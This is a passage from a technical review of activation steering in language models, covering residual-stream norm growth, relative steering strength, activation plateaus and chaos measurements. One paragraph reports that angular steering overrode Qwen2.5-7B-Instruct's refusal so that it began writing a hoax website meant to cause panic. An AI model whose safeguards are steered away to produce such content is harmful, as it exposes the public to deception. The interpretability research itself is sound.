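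The growth is often uneven. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) finds that in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the length stays fairly stable for the first three-quarters of the depth and then rises sharply. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the first and last layers change the length a lot, while most middle layers change it little. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) describes the growth in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as exponential.

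Some growth follows from the architecture. When a block adds an update $f$ to a stream $h$,

$$\lVert h+f\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2+\lVert f\rVert^2+2\,h\cdot f.$$

In the random model, the last term is close to zero and the norm of the residual stream still grows. The norm shrinks only if updates consistently oppose the existing stream. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, consider this unlikely in a space with so many dimensions.

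Independent updates of equal size can't explain all of the growth. They would make the stream grow with the square root of depth, by a factor of 5.7 between layer 1 and layer 32. Llama's stream grows by a factor of 8.8, which would take 77 layers with such updates. Its blocks must therefore add larger updates at greater depth, add updates that point partly in the direction of the stream, or both.

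There are reasons to expect the length of the residual stream to grow both linearly and exponentially with depth. Figliolia and Millidge point out that early in training, block outputs tend to point the same way as the original embedding. Updates that all point the same way make the length grow in proportion to depth, so 32 of them would give a factor of 32. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues argue in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (2025) that later blocks need larger outputs to have any influence, because overwriting the sum of $L$ independent unit updates takes an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$. If a block writes a perpendicular update as long as the stream, the stream grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and ten such blocks lengthen it 32-fold. Training usually penalises large weights, so Franke and colleagues suspect that the model gets its larger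 outputs from the learned scaling factors inside the normalisation.

Indirect evidence also suggests that updates resemble one another. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) measured the similarity of the residual stream across depths in sixteen language models. In fifteen of them, the stream was more similar than perpendicular updates would make it, and correlations between the updates explained most of the excess. However, their similarity measure ignores rotations, so the result doesn't prove that the updates share a direction.

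Layer numbers are therefore a poor substitute for activation lengths in the theory. If the updates are independent and each is small next to the stream, the random model's relative gain is about $(\lVert h_L\rVert/\lVert h_\ell\rVert)^{c-1}$, regardless of how the stream's length grows across layers. An 8.8-fold increase in length then gives a relative gain of 0.34 for $c=0.5$ and 3.0 for $c=1.5$, a much wider spread than square-root growth gave. The formula does not hold where updates line up with the stream.

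### What the next block receives

RMSNorm divides an activation by its length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{N}(h)=\sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\odot g,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Doubling $h$ leaves $\mathrm{N}(h)$ unchanged. The next block therefore responds to a steering vector only insofar as the vector turns the activation.

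Suppose the vector has length 10 and lies at right angles to the activation. Adding it turns an activation of length 10 by 45 degrees and one of length 100 by only 5.7 degrees, because the tangent of the angle is the vector's length divided by the activation's. The last column below shows how long the vector must be to produce the same turn at every layer.

| Activation length | Turn from a vector of length 10 | Vector length for a 19.3° turn |
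|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.4° | 1.75 |
| 10 | 45.0° | 3.5 |
| 30 | 18.4° | 10.5 |
| 100 | 5.7° | 35 |
| 300 | 1.9° | 105 |

Real steering vectors are rarely exactly perpendicular to the activation. For relative strength $\rho$ and an angle $\varphi$ between vector and activation, the turn $\theta$ satisfies

$$\tan\theta=\frac{\rho\sin\varphi}{1+\rho\cos\varphi}.$$

The gains also stretch some coordinates more than others, so two edits with the same angle in the stream can affect the block's input quite differently.

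A vector extracted at the layer where it will be used partly corrects for this automatically, because differences between activations tend to be larger where activations are longer. In a vision-language model steered at layers 22 to 24, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports mean activation lengths of about 244 to 391 and difference-of-means vectors of length 33 to 59, roughly a seventh of the activation length. The vector loses this correction if the user applies it at a different layer or rescales it to length one.

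Panickssery and colleagues moved a layer-13 vector to other layers of Llama 2. If activations in that model grew by the same factor at each layer, reaching 8.8-fold over 24 layers, they would be 44% larger at layer 17 than at layer 13, and the vector's relative strength would be 30% lower. This dilution probably contributed to the steep drop in the vector's effect around layer 17, but it does not explain how sudden the drop was.

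### Both failures in Qwen3-8B

A search for steering vectors in Qwen3-8B, which computed candidates from the Jacobians between pairs of layers, added vectors at a fixed scale of 10 in most experiments. But the lengths of the model's MLP outputs vary about 50-fold across layers, from 5–15 in early layers to 100–700 in late ones. In an early layer, the steering vector was about as long as the MLP's output, and the model wrote incoherent text. Vectors added in late layers, where a length of 10 can be as little as 1.4% of the MLP output's length, had only weak effects.

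Setting each vector's length to 0.35 times the length of the residual stream gave more consistently coherent effects across layers. A perpendicular vector of this length turns the residual stream by 19.3 degrees, as shown in the table. The evidence is informal, since the rescaled runs covered one model and two prompts.

Some differences between layers remained after the correction. Certain vectors added in the earliest layers still produced incoherent text, and vectors added in the last third of the model still changed the output less than those added in the middle. Differences in activation length can't explain this, because the relative strength was now the same at every layer. The remaining differences must come from how later layers process the turned activation.

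### Relative strength in practice

The same raw coefficient can have a different relative strength even in two versions of one model. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, steered a Qwen model whose weights had been compressed to four bits. Compression raised the activation length at layer 10 from about 50 to about 430, so a coefficient of 60 in the compressed model had the same relative strength, 0.14, as a coefficient of about 7 in the original.

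The same problem affects comparisons between models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris, using raw vectors, a fixed coefficient and a fixed layer. The vector's length as a fraction of the activation's varied between 0.12 and 0.27, with no clear relation to model size. The effect grew steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but because the relative vector length also varied, this doesn't by itself show that larger models are easier to steer.

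Wu and colleagues then fixed the relative strength and chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts before testing on another. The effect was still present at every model size but no longer had a significant trend (slope 0.31 per doubling of model size, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). Correcting the units, the way of scoring the output, or the choice of layer and strength was enough on its own to remove the apparent trend.

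Recent papers therefore increasingly report the ratio of the steering vector's length to the activation's length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) rescales all vectors at a layer to a common length $m_\ell$, measures the mean activation length $r_\ell$ on unsteered text, and reports $|\alpha|m_\ell/r_\ell$ next to each coefficient $\alpha$. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) goes further and scales the vector to the length of each token's own activation.

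A layer's average activation length is a useful reference only if activations at that layer have similar lengths, and mostly they do. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) finds that the standard deviation of the length is at most 8.5% of the mean in the later layers of four models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports similarly tight clustering in seven models. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) report in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that lengths can vary much more in Gemma models, and they suspect the cause is the extra normalisation that Gemma applies to each block's output.

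The first token of the prompt is a more serious exception. Gahtan and colleagues found that its activation length spikes 310-fold at layer 2 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, and 11-fold at layer 7 of the 48-layer Gemma-3-12b. If one token in a hundred has an activation 310 times as long as the others, the mean length is about four times that of an ordinary token. A relative strength reported as 0.1 is then 0.41 for nearly all of the text.

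Relative strength also doesn't indicate how large an edit is safe. *FearCaut-Qwen* uses the length of the measured difference as its unit. It rejects the full activation length because one such unit would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data and was expected to produce incoherent text. At the ratios reported above for working interventions, between about 0.1 and 0.35, an edit perpendicular to the activation turns it by roughly 6 to 19 degrees.

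### Why the wanted words rise and then fall

Choosing the right units doesn't determine how much to add. When Wu and colleagues increased the relative strength, the effect rose, peaked at a low to moderate strength, and then declined.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a related pattern for individual words. Their model is much simpler than a transformer. It gives each context an activation $h$ and computes the logits as $Wh$, with no normalisation and no later layers. It fits its training data perfectly, and its vocabulary splits neatly into concepts. The steering vector is the mean activation over contexts that show the target concept minus the mean over contexts that don't.

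For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after the first kind of context minus its average log-probability after the second. Because the logits are linear in $h$, the vector $v$ adds $M(z)$ to the logit of token $z$, up to a constant that softmax ignores. At steering strength $\alpha$, the probability of $z$ is therefore

$$p_\alpha(z)=\frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

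Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z)=M(z)-\mathbb{E}_\alpha[M],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\alpha[M]$ is the average of $M$ over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its own $M$ is above this average. But steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with high $M$, so the average keeps rising. Sooner or later it overtakes every token except those with the very highest $M$, and from then on the overtaken tokens lose probability.

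In an example with three words and made-up values, the target concept is joy, and $M$ is 3 for "ecstatic", 2 for "happy" and 0 for "the".

| $\alpha$ | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

"Happy" peaks at about $\alpha=1.7$ and then gives way to "ecstatic". By the theorem, every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls as $\alpha$ increases, except that tokens with the highest $M$ always rise and those with the lowest always fall. Words outside the target concept peak earlier than words inside it, so over a range of strengths the concept becomes more likely while the model still has several suitable words to choose from. The peaks also depend on the context, so no single $\alpha$ is best for every prompt.

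Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for this pattern in eleven language models and twelve concepts, and most of the concept words they tracked did rise and fall. The theory was less accurate about which words dominate at high strength. It predicts words with extreme values of $M$, which was generally true for steering at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers, presumably because the later blocks change how the vector affects the logits.

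The theorem also can't explain the decline that Wu and colleagues saw in the log-probability of the target concept minus that of a control, such as Paris minus Tokyo. In the simple model, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities changes by exactly $\alpha$ times the difference in their $M$, so it never reverses direction as $\alpha$ grows. It does reverse in a real model, which has normalisation and later blocks that the simple model leaves out.

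### What happens at very large strengths

These two parts can, however, be analysed when $\alpha$ is very large and the logits approach $W_U\,\mathrm{N}(v)$ for every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this limit using the fact that normalisation caps how much each block can add.

1. Whatever its input, RMSNorm returns a vector no longer than $\sqrt d$ times the largest gain $|g_i|$.
2. An MLP is a continuous function, so its outputs have a maximum length over inputs of limited length. An attention step takes weighted averages of value vectors, computed from normalised inputs, and multiplies them by a fixed matrix, so its output has a maximum length too.
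3. The blocks above the injection layer therefore add a total $R(\alpha)$ whose length never exceeds some constant $B$. Unrolling them gives $\tilde h_L=h_\ell+\alpha v+R(\alpha)$.
4. Divide by $\alpha$. The result is $v+(h_\ell+R(\alpha))/\alpha$, and the second term is at most $(\lVert h_\ell\rVert+B)/\alpha$ long, so it vanishes as $\alpha$ grows.
5. Normalisation ignores the division by a positive number. Hence $\mathrm{N}(\tilde h_L)$ approaches $\mathrm{N}(v)$, and the logits approach $W_U\,\mathrm{N}(v)$.

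The prompt enters only through $h_\ell$ and $R(\alpha)$, and both drop out in the limit. For large negative $\alpha$, the logits approach $W_U\,\mathrm{N}(-v)$, which with RMSNorm reverses the ranking of all tokens. The argument holds only at positions that receive the vector, so unsteered tokens that follow a steered prompt needn't approach either limit.

Steps 3 and 4 also imply that $\alpha v$ must be about ten times as long as $\lVert h_\ell\rVert+B$ to guarantee that the final activation lies within 5.7 degrees of $v$. If the activation has length 10 at an early layer and the blocks above can add up to 300, $\alpha v$ needs a length of about 3,100, which is a relative strength of 310. Near the top of the same model, where the activation has length 300 and the remaining blocks can add only 10, the same length is a relative strength of about 10.

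Steering at the early layer can nevertheless make the output incoherent while the logits are still far from $W_U\,\mathrm{N}(v)$. At a relative strength of 10, adding a vector perpendicular to the activation already brings the activation within 5.7 degrees of $v$, so the next block's input is almost entirely $v$. Later blocks still produce their usual large outputs, but they compute them from a stream that retains almost nothing of the prompt.

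The limit also helps explain which words become most likely. It applies the unembedding directly to $v$, as the logit lens does, and this works better for vectors from layers near the output. When steering towards joy at $\alpha=200$, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found words such as "happiness" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens. Across their experiments, the most likely tokens were more closely related to the target concept with steering at middle and late layers than at early ones.

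They suggest choosing $\alpha$ by first finding the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then searching lower strengths for the one that expresses the concept most while keeping quality loss within a chosen limit.

### Steering without changing the length

If later blocks respond only to direction, one could rotate the activation by a chosen angle without changing its length. The angle would then set the steering strength, regardless of the layer's scale. Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering does this in a plane spanned by the target direction and a second direction. They used it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to control the response to a request for a hoax website meant to cause panic. The model refused when steered to 20 degrees, began to write the site at 200 degrees, and condemned the idea and offered a responsible alternative at 300 degrees.

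They argue for rotation because RMSNorm discards length anyway, so adding a vector before a normalisation step already amounts to a rotation. Aparin and Gaintseva tested a related assumption in seven models, with four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained simple classifiers to recognise each concept from the activation, from the activation rescaled to length one, and from its length alone. Rescaling hardly affected accuracy, and classifiers trained on length alone did little better than chance, so these concepts are encoded in the activation's direction. The test doesn't show that changing the length is harmless, because length might have another role in the model.

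Rotation did worse than addition when Xenos and colleagues compared Angular Steering with ordinary difference-of-means vectors on three models. On a 0-to-100 test of expressing emotions, Angular Steering scored 18 to 27, barely above the unsteered models' 17 to 23, while the added vectors scored 59 to 79. These scores include only settings that kept the text fluent and on topic. Angular Steering also confines the edit to a fixed plane, so the two methods differ in more than their effect on the activation's length.

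Aparin and Gaintseva isolated the effect of activation length by comparing two methods that bring each activation to the same target cosine $\gamma$ with the steering direction. Spherical steering rotates the activation and keeps its length, while the other method adds just enough of the steering vector and lets the activation grow. At high $\gamma$, spherical steering often did much more damage to the model's prediction of ordinary text and to its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When they lengthened the spherically steered activations by 20% at $\gamma=0.7$, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell by a factor of about 1.8. The measures of the intended effect stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths they tried.

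The two versions point in the same direction, so after normalisation the next attention step receives the same input in both. Their directions can differ only once the block adds its output to the stream. As Figliolia and Millidge note, the same update turns a short stream more than a long one. Length therefore still affects how easily later blocks can change the stream's direction.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has room for both the concept and the rest of the context. If an activation starts out perpendicular to the steering direction, turning it to $\gamma=0.7$ at constant length shrinks its original content to 71% of its former size, while later blocks keep adding updates of the usual size. Addition avoids this by letting the activation grow. Lengthening the turned activation by 20% brings the original content back to 86%. This was the longest of the four lengths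 they tried and gave the lowest perplexity, so the best length may be greater still.

One of their results doesn't fit so well. When they added the same fixed vector to every token and then shrank each activation back to its original length, the model behaved much as it did without the shrinking, so how evenly the steering affects different tokens must also matter. All of these experiments steered at a single depth, three-quarters of the way up, so they don't show whether rotation makes layers easier to compare. Adding a vector at a fixed relative strength already removes most of the difference in scale, without shrinking the activation's original content.

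## Do trained language models amplify or absorb perturbations?

At equal relative strength, a steering vector rotates the activation by roughly the same angle at every layer. How much of that rotation reaches the output depends on the later blocks, which training changes substantially. A random residual network cannot shrink a typical small perturbation, but trained language models absorb some perturbations almost entirely and amplify others many times over. Sometimes whether a model absorbs or amplifies an edit depends only on the edit's size.

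### Plateaus in GPT-2

Most of the evidence comes from one procedure. Researchers run a model on a short text and record the last token's activation at an early layer. They then run the model again with an edited copy of that activation and measure how far the final activation moves. Repeating this with larger edits gives a curve of distance moved against edit size. If the later layers acted like a fixed matrix, the curve would be a straight line through the origin.

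The edit can move the activation in some direction or towards the activation from a different prompt. Many studies rotate the activation instead of adding to it, which keeps its length constant, and report the size of the edit as an angle.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, edited the residual stream of GPT-2 small after the first block. Rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the next-token probabilities until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they rotated artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output changed from the start. They called the region around a real activation where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

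Turning an activation by 40 degrees requires adding a perpendicular vector of relative strength 0.84. The vectors that gave coherent steering in Qwen3-8B had a relative strength of 0.35. The comparison is loose because the models, layers and numbers of edited tokens differ, but it suggests that a steering vector must be more effective than a random vector of the same length to have any effect.

Superposition may explain why a trained model ignores such large edits. Language models seem to represent far more concepts, or features, than they have dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, but so many directions can't all be perpendicular, so every active feature slightly activates many others. This noise would build up with depth if each layer passed it on, so Heimersheim and Mendel expected later layers to suppress weak feature activations and respond to strong ones. By their rough estimate,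 a real activation contains about 100 active features out of 20,000. A random perturbation spreads over many features and leaves most of them too weak to matter. They also conceded that GPT-2 might simply behave strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces.

A second result in the same post has held up less well. The plateau seemed shorter toward another real activation than toward an artificial one, as expected if a step between real activations concentrates its length in a few features. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. Moving from the original activation $b$ toward a target $t$, along $t-b$, also removes part of $b$, and that alone changes the output a lot. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, at layer 6 and averaged over about 2 million tokens, real and artificial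 differences had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim has since noted in the original post that he is less confident in the result.

Lee and Heimersheim tested only straight-line edits. A rotation at constant length discards whatever part of the direction lies along $b$, so their objection applies less clearly to the rotations in the original post. They also found that uniformly random directions change the output less than random directions whose covariance matches that of real activations. Almost any structured direction will therefore seem to have an unusually large effect when compared with a uniformly random one.

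### Stable regions appear during training

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved step by step from one prompt's activation to another's in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". Along the path between them, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then hardly changed again. When the two prompts differed only in whether a cloud of "mist" or "dust" rose from a book, the output changed at a nearly constant rate along the path.

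Janiak and colleagues concluded that "very" and "in" lie in different stable regions, while "mist" and "dust" probably share one. The curves show change as a fraction of the total difference between the two prompts, so a straight curve doesn't mean the model reacts more strongly.

They then took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The median curve was nearly straight in randomly initialised models and became steeper in the middle as training went on. Larger models had steeper curves than smaller ones. So models learn plateaus during training, and random-network theory can't be expected to predict them. In random networks with saturating units, small relative differences grow and very large ones shrink. Training roughly reverses this around a real activation, where small edits fade and larger ones grow.

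Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last MLP of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign while the path between two dissimilar prompts crossed one visible edge, so the edge of a region isn't the threshold of any single neuron. The jump also appeared, though it was smoother, when the edit was made after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of after layer 1. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

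### Many small corrections make a sharp edge

In experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, the jump came from the layers above the edit, each of which flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the edge between them. Moving the edit to a later layer had the opposite effect, because fewer layers remained above it. When the number of layers between the edit and the measurement was held constant, early layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than late ones.

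The experimenters then froze one kind of component at a time, fixing its output at every layer to its average over all steps of the path. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, but freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, the model's normalisation step, gave almost the same curves as the original, but it was fine-tuned from the original, so its MLPs may have taken over something that LayerNorm used to do. The MLPs' Jacobians were small along the plateaus and large at the edge, where many neurons also switched on or off within a short distance. These measurements come from a few example prompts in one model.

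A small calculation shows how gentle corrections add up to a sharp edge. Let $t$ be the position on a line between two real activations, with $t=0$ at one and $t=1$ at the other, and suppose every layer nudges the point towards the nearer end:

$$t \;\to\; t + 0.2\,t(1-t)(2t-1).$$

Layers near either end of the network multiply small differences by 0.8, and layers in the middle multiply them by 1.1. The value 0.2 is made up, but any small positive value gives the same pattern.

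| Position of the edit | After 10 layers | After 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

After 30 layers, the first 40% of the path accounts for 1% of the change, and the middle 10% accounts for 90%. No layer contains a threshold. The gain over 30 layers for a tiny edit is about 0.001 at the end of the path and about 17 in the middle. For an edit that covers the whole path, it is exactly 1.

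### Some directions break the plateau sooner

If plateaus are a form of error correction for features, a model should respond more readily to an edit along one feature than to an equally large edit spread over several. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this mainly in Gemma-2-9B, a model from the family in which Janiak and colleagues had not seen the usual pattern. They rotated the activation at layer 2 and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this change passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest change that both directions could reach separately.

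They also rotated towards mixtures of the two directions. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions, and $\alpha(\varphi)$ that of a mixture with proportions $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. (These $\alpha$'s are angles, not steering strengths.) The measurements fit a curve called a superellipse:

$$\frac{1}{\sin^p\alpha(\varphi)}=\Big(\frac{\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\Big)^p+\Big(\frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\Big)^p.$$

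With $p=2$ this curve is an ellipse. As $p$ grows, it approaches a rectangle, so a mixture of the two directions has to go further than either direction alone before the plateau breaks.

| Type of direction | Mean exponent $p$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (difference of means for a concept) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder (a learned dictionary of features) | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
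| MELBO (chosen to maximise the later change) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The median exponent for contrastive directions, which are built like many steering vectors, was 2.30. The randomly paired differences are the most informative control because they differ from contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept. The contrastive result held in five more models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B). It also held for other layers, thresholds and measures of change, with means between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

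An exponent above 2 matters because of what $p=2$ rules out. Suppose the response to an edit $v$ depends on a sum over feature directions $f_i$,

$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p,$$

where $w_i$ is the sensitivity to feature $i$. Take two perpendicular features with the same sensitivity $w$ and an edit of length one between them. For $p=2$, the sum is $w(\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi)=w$ whatever the mixture, so nothing marks out the features themselves. For $p=4$, an even mixture gives only $w/2$, and each feature is a peak of sensitivity. More generally, the sum for $p=2$ equals $v^\top A v$ for some matrix $A$. Such a matrix has no more independent directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so it can't favour each of a much larger number of features over its mixtures. Superposition requires exactly that.

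A fixed Jacobian $J$ also gives an exponent of 2, because the change it predicts has squared length $\lVert Jv\rVert^2=v^\top J^\top J v$, which is quadratic in $v$. The exponent for a single pair of directions could be above or below 2 if $J$ maps them to overlapping outputs, but these deviations roughly average out in the random controls. Exponents that stay above 2 over hundreds of pairs are therefore evidence that no fixed Jacobian describes edits large enough to break a plateau.

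The preference for pure directions is small, however. By the formula, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must go further than either one alone by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$, measured by the sine of the angle, which is 5% further for $p=2.3$. If the formula also held for an edit spread evenly over 100 features, the factor would be $100^{1/2-1/p}$, or 35% further.

The true preference may be stronger, because contrastive directions only approximate the features the model uses. In a small denoising network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. However, when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponent, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They also note that plateaus might come from a general pull towards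 typical activations, without correction of individual features.

### Steering as a move between basins

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a pull in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They passed circles of activations through a few layers and measured how fast the output moved as the input moved around each circle. The output moved slowly near a real activation and fastest at about 90 degrees on either side. On a circle through two real activations, a ridge of fast movement separated two basins of slow movement. Two artificial activations with realistic statistics usually shared one basin. The ridge was higher for a real pair than for an artificial pair between 94% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the model.

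Artificial activations also shrank in norm at many layers, while real ones nearly always grew. Random updates would almost never cause this, because an update has to oppose the residual stream to shrink it. After more layers, the artificial activations began to grow at the normal rate, as if the model had moved them to a more typical region. In many of these tests, Finlayson and colleagues removed most of the context to isolate the MLPs, so the results are weaker evidence about attention.

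In this picture, a steering vector works when it moves the activation over a ridge into another basin. Along the direction from English to Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B, activations in one basin produced English tokens and those in the other produced Chinese tokens. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues moved the activation of only the first response token into a basin associated with refusal, and the model then refused to explain why the sky is blue.

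If this picture is right, a fixed strength will leave some tokens short of the target basin and push others past its centre. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose the strength separately for each token, setting it where the output changed most slowly. On 10,000 tokens of web text, this modestly raised the share of Chinese next tokens, from 74.8% with the best fixed strength to 77.9%. Choosing the ideal strength for every token with hindsight gave 82.4%.

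### Studies that find chaos

Other studies measure Lyapunov-style growth rates, a tool from chaos theory, and often describe language models as unstable. That term is well defined when a model repeats one block, as the 96-million-parameter language model in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) does. Its largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.196 after training, which means that the fastest-growing perturbation increases by about 22% per step. Ordinary transformers have a limited number of different layers, so a growth rate describes only the layers measured.

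Two studies appear to contradict each other about where perturbations grow. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng et al., 2025) reports contraction in shallow layers and divergence in deep ones. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) reports rapid growth in the first few layers, a level stretch in the middle and shrinkage at the end. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal et al., 2026) reports that a perturbation can vanish, explode or behave predictably, depending on its size.

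| Study | Model | Edit | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2-14B | one coordinate of one token, changed by 0.01 or by 1% | each coordinate one layer later |
| Jaca and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | small random change to one token's embedding | size of the change at every layer |
| Islam and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B | chosen directions in the input embedding, with sizes down to $10^{-10}$ | change in the final activation divided by the size of the edit |

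Much of the disagreement about depth comes from measuring change in different units. Li and colleagues count a coordinate as convergent if it changes by less than the original perturbation. Qwen2-14B has 5,120 coordinates per token. If each changed by a tenth of the perturbation, all would count as convergent, but the full change vector would be about seven times as long as the perturbation. Their map of shallow convergence is therefore compatible with a gain well above 1. The map is also based on a single example sentence, "Cats are animals".

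Jaca and colleagues track the absolute size of the perturbation without adjusting for the stream's own growth. In Qwen2-14B, Li and colleagues found that activations grow by about 32% per layer over the first nine layers and by 8% per layer after that. A perturbation that grew by 20% per layer in the early layers would have a gain above 1 but a relative gain below 1. So a perturbation could grow in absolute terms in a model's early layers while shrinking relative to the stream.

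The size of the perturbation explains why a model can look both perfectly linear and strongly nonlinear. In the middle layers, Jaca and colleagues found that the change was proportional to the initial perturbation, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, but they used tiny perturbations. Their result is compatible with plateaus, because a tiny edit on a plateau also has a proportional effect, with a small constant. That slope looks flat on a graph whose vertical scale is large enough to show the jump off the plateau.

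Islam and colleagues studied even smaller edits, at scales where rounding in computer arithmetic matters. Below a certain size, an edit disappears in rounding and the output stays exactly the same. Slightly larger edits flip the last digits of some numbers, and later layers amplify these rounding errors by about the same amount whatever the direction of the edit. At a size of 0.1, the growth followed the Jacobian again, and direction mattered. The microscopic ranges over which the output stays constant are unrelated to activation plateaus, which extend over tens of degrees. For steering vectors of ordinary strength, this chaotic behaviour is mostly irrelevant, except when two candidate next tokens are almost exactly tied.

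The direction of a perturbation has the largest effect on how much it grows or shrinks. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Islam and colleagues computed the Jacobian from the embedding to the final activation in Llama 3.1 8B. It multiplies the length of a small edit by 615 in the most sensitive direction and by about $3\times10^{-9}$ in the least sensitive. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* also reports both growth and contraction within the same layer. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian have magnitude greater than 1.

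The same work multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers and found an effective rank of 6.7 out of 4,096, meaning that about seven directions account for most of the total squared gain. In OLMo 3 7B, training reduced the effective rank from 326 to 42, so the concentration is mostly learned, like the plateaus. The effective rank can be this low even if no edit shrinks. For example, it would be about 8 if seven directions had a gain of 200 and the other 4,089 had a gain of 1. Ostrow and colleagues found that the leading directions of an averaged Jacobian and the principal components of the activations both cause larger changes than random directions in four open models.

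One result from Li and colleagues remains hard to reconcile with absorption. At every layer, they set the 5% of activation entries closest to zero to exactly zero, and accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. If the entries roughly follow a bell curve, this edit changes an activation by less than 1% of its length. However, they edited every token at every layer, while the plateau experiments mostly edit one token at one layer, so errors could have accumulated faster than later layers removed them. Steering usually falls between the two, since it changes many tokens at a single layer.

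Stability within one pass through the layers also doesn't guarantee stable text. Jaca and colleagues generated long answers from pairs of slightly different runs. In about 90% of the pairs, both runs chose identical tokens for a while, and the difference between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the two texts quickly diverged.

### Why one gain number per layer is not enough

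A measured gain can still help predict whether a perturbation will make a model answer wrongly. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reworded multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning, tracked the resulting difference in activations through a few layers, and gave each rewrite a score. The score combined the difference's initial size, its gain and the model's original margin for the correct answer. A rewrite that turned a right answer into a wrong one scored higher than a harmless rewrite 95% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 91% of the time in Gemma 4 31B.

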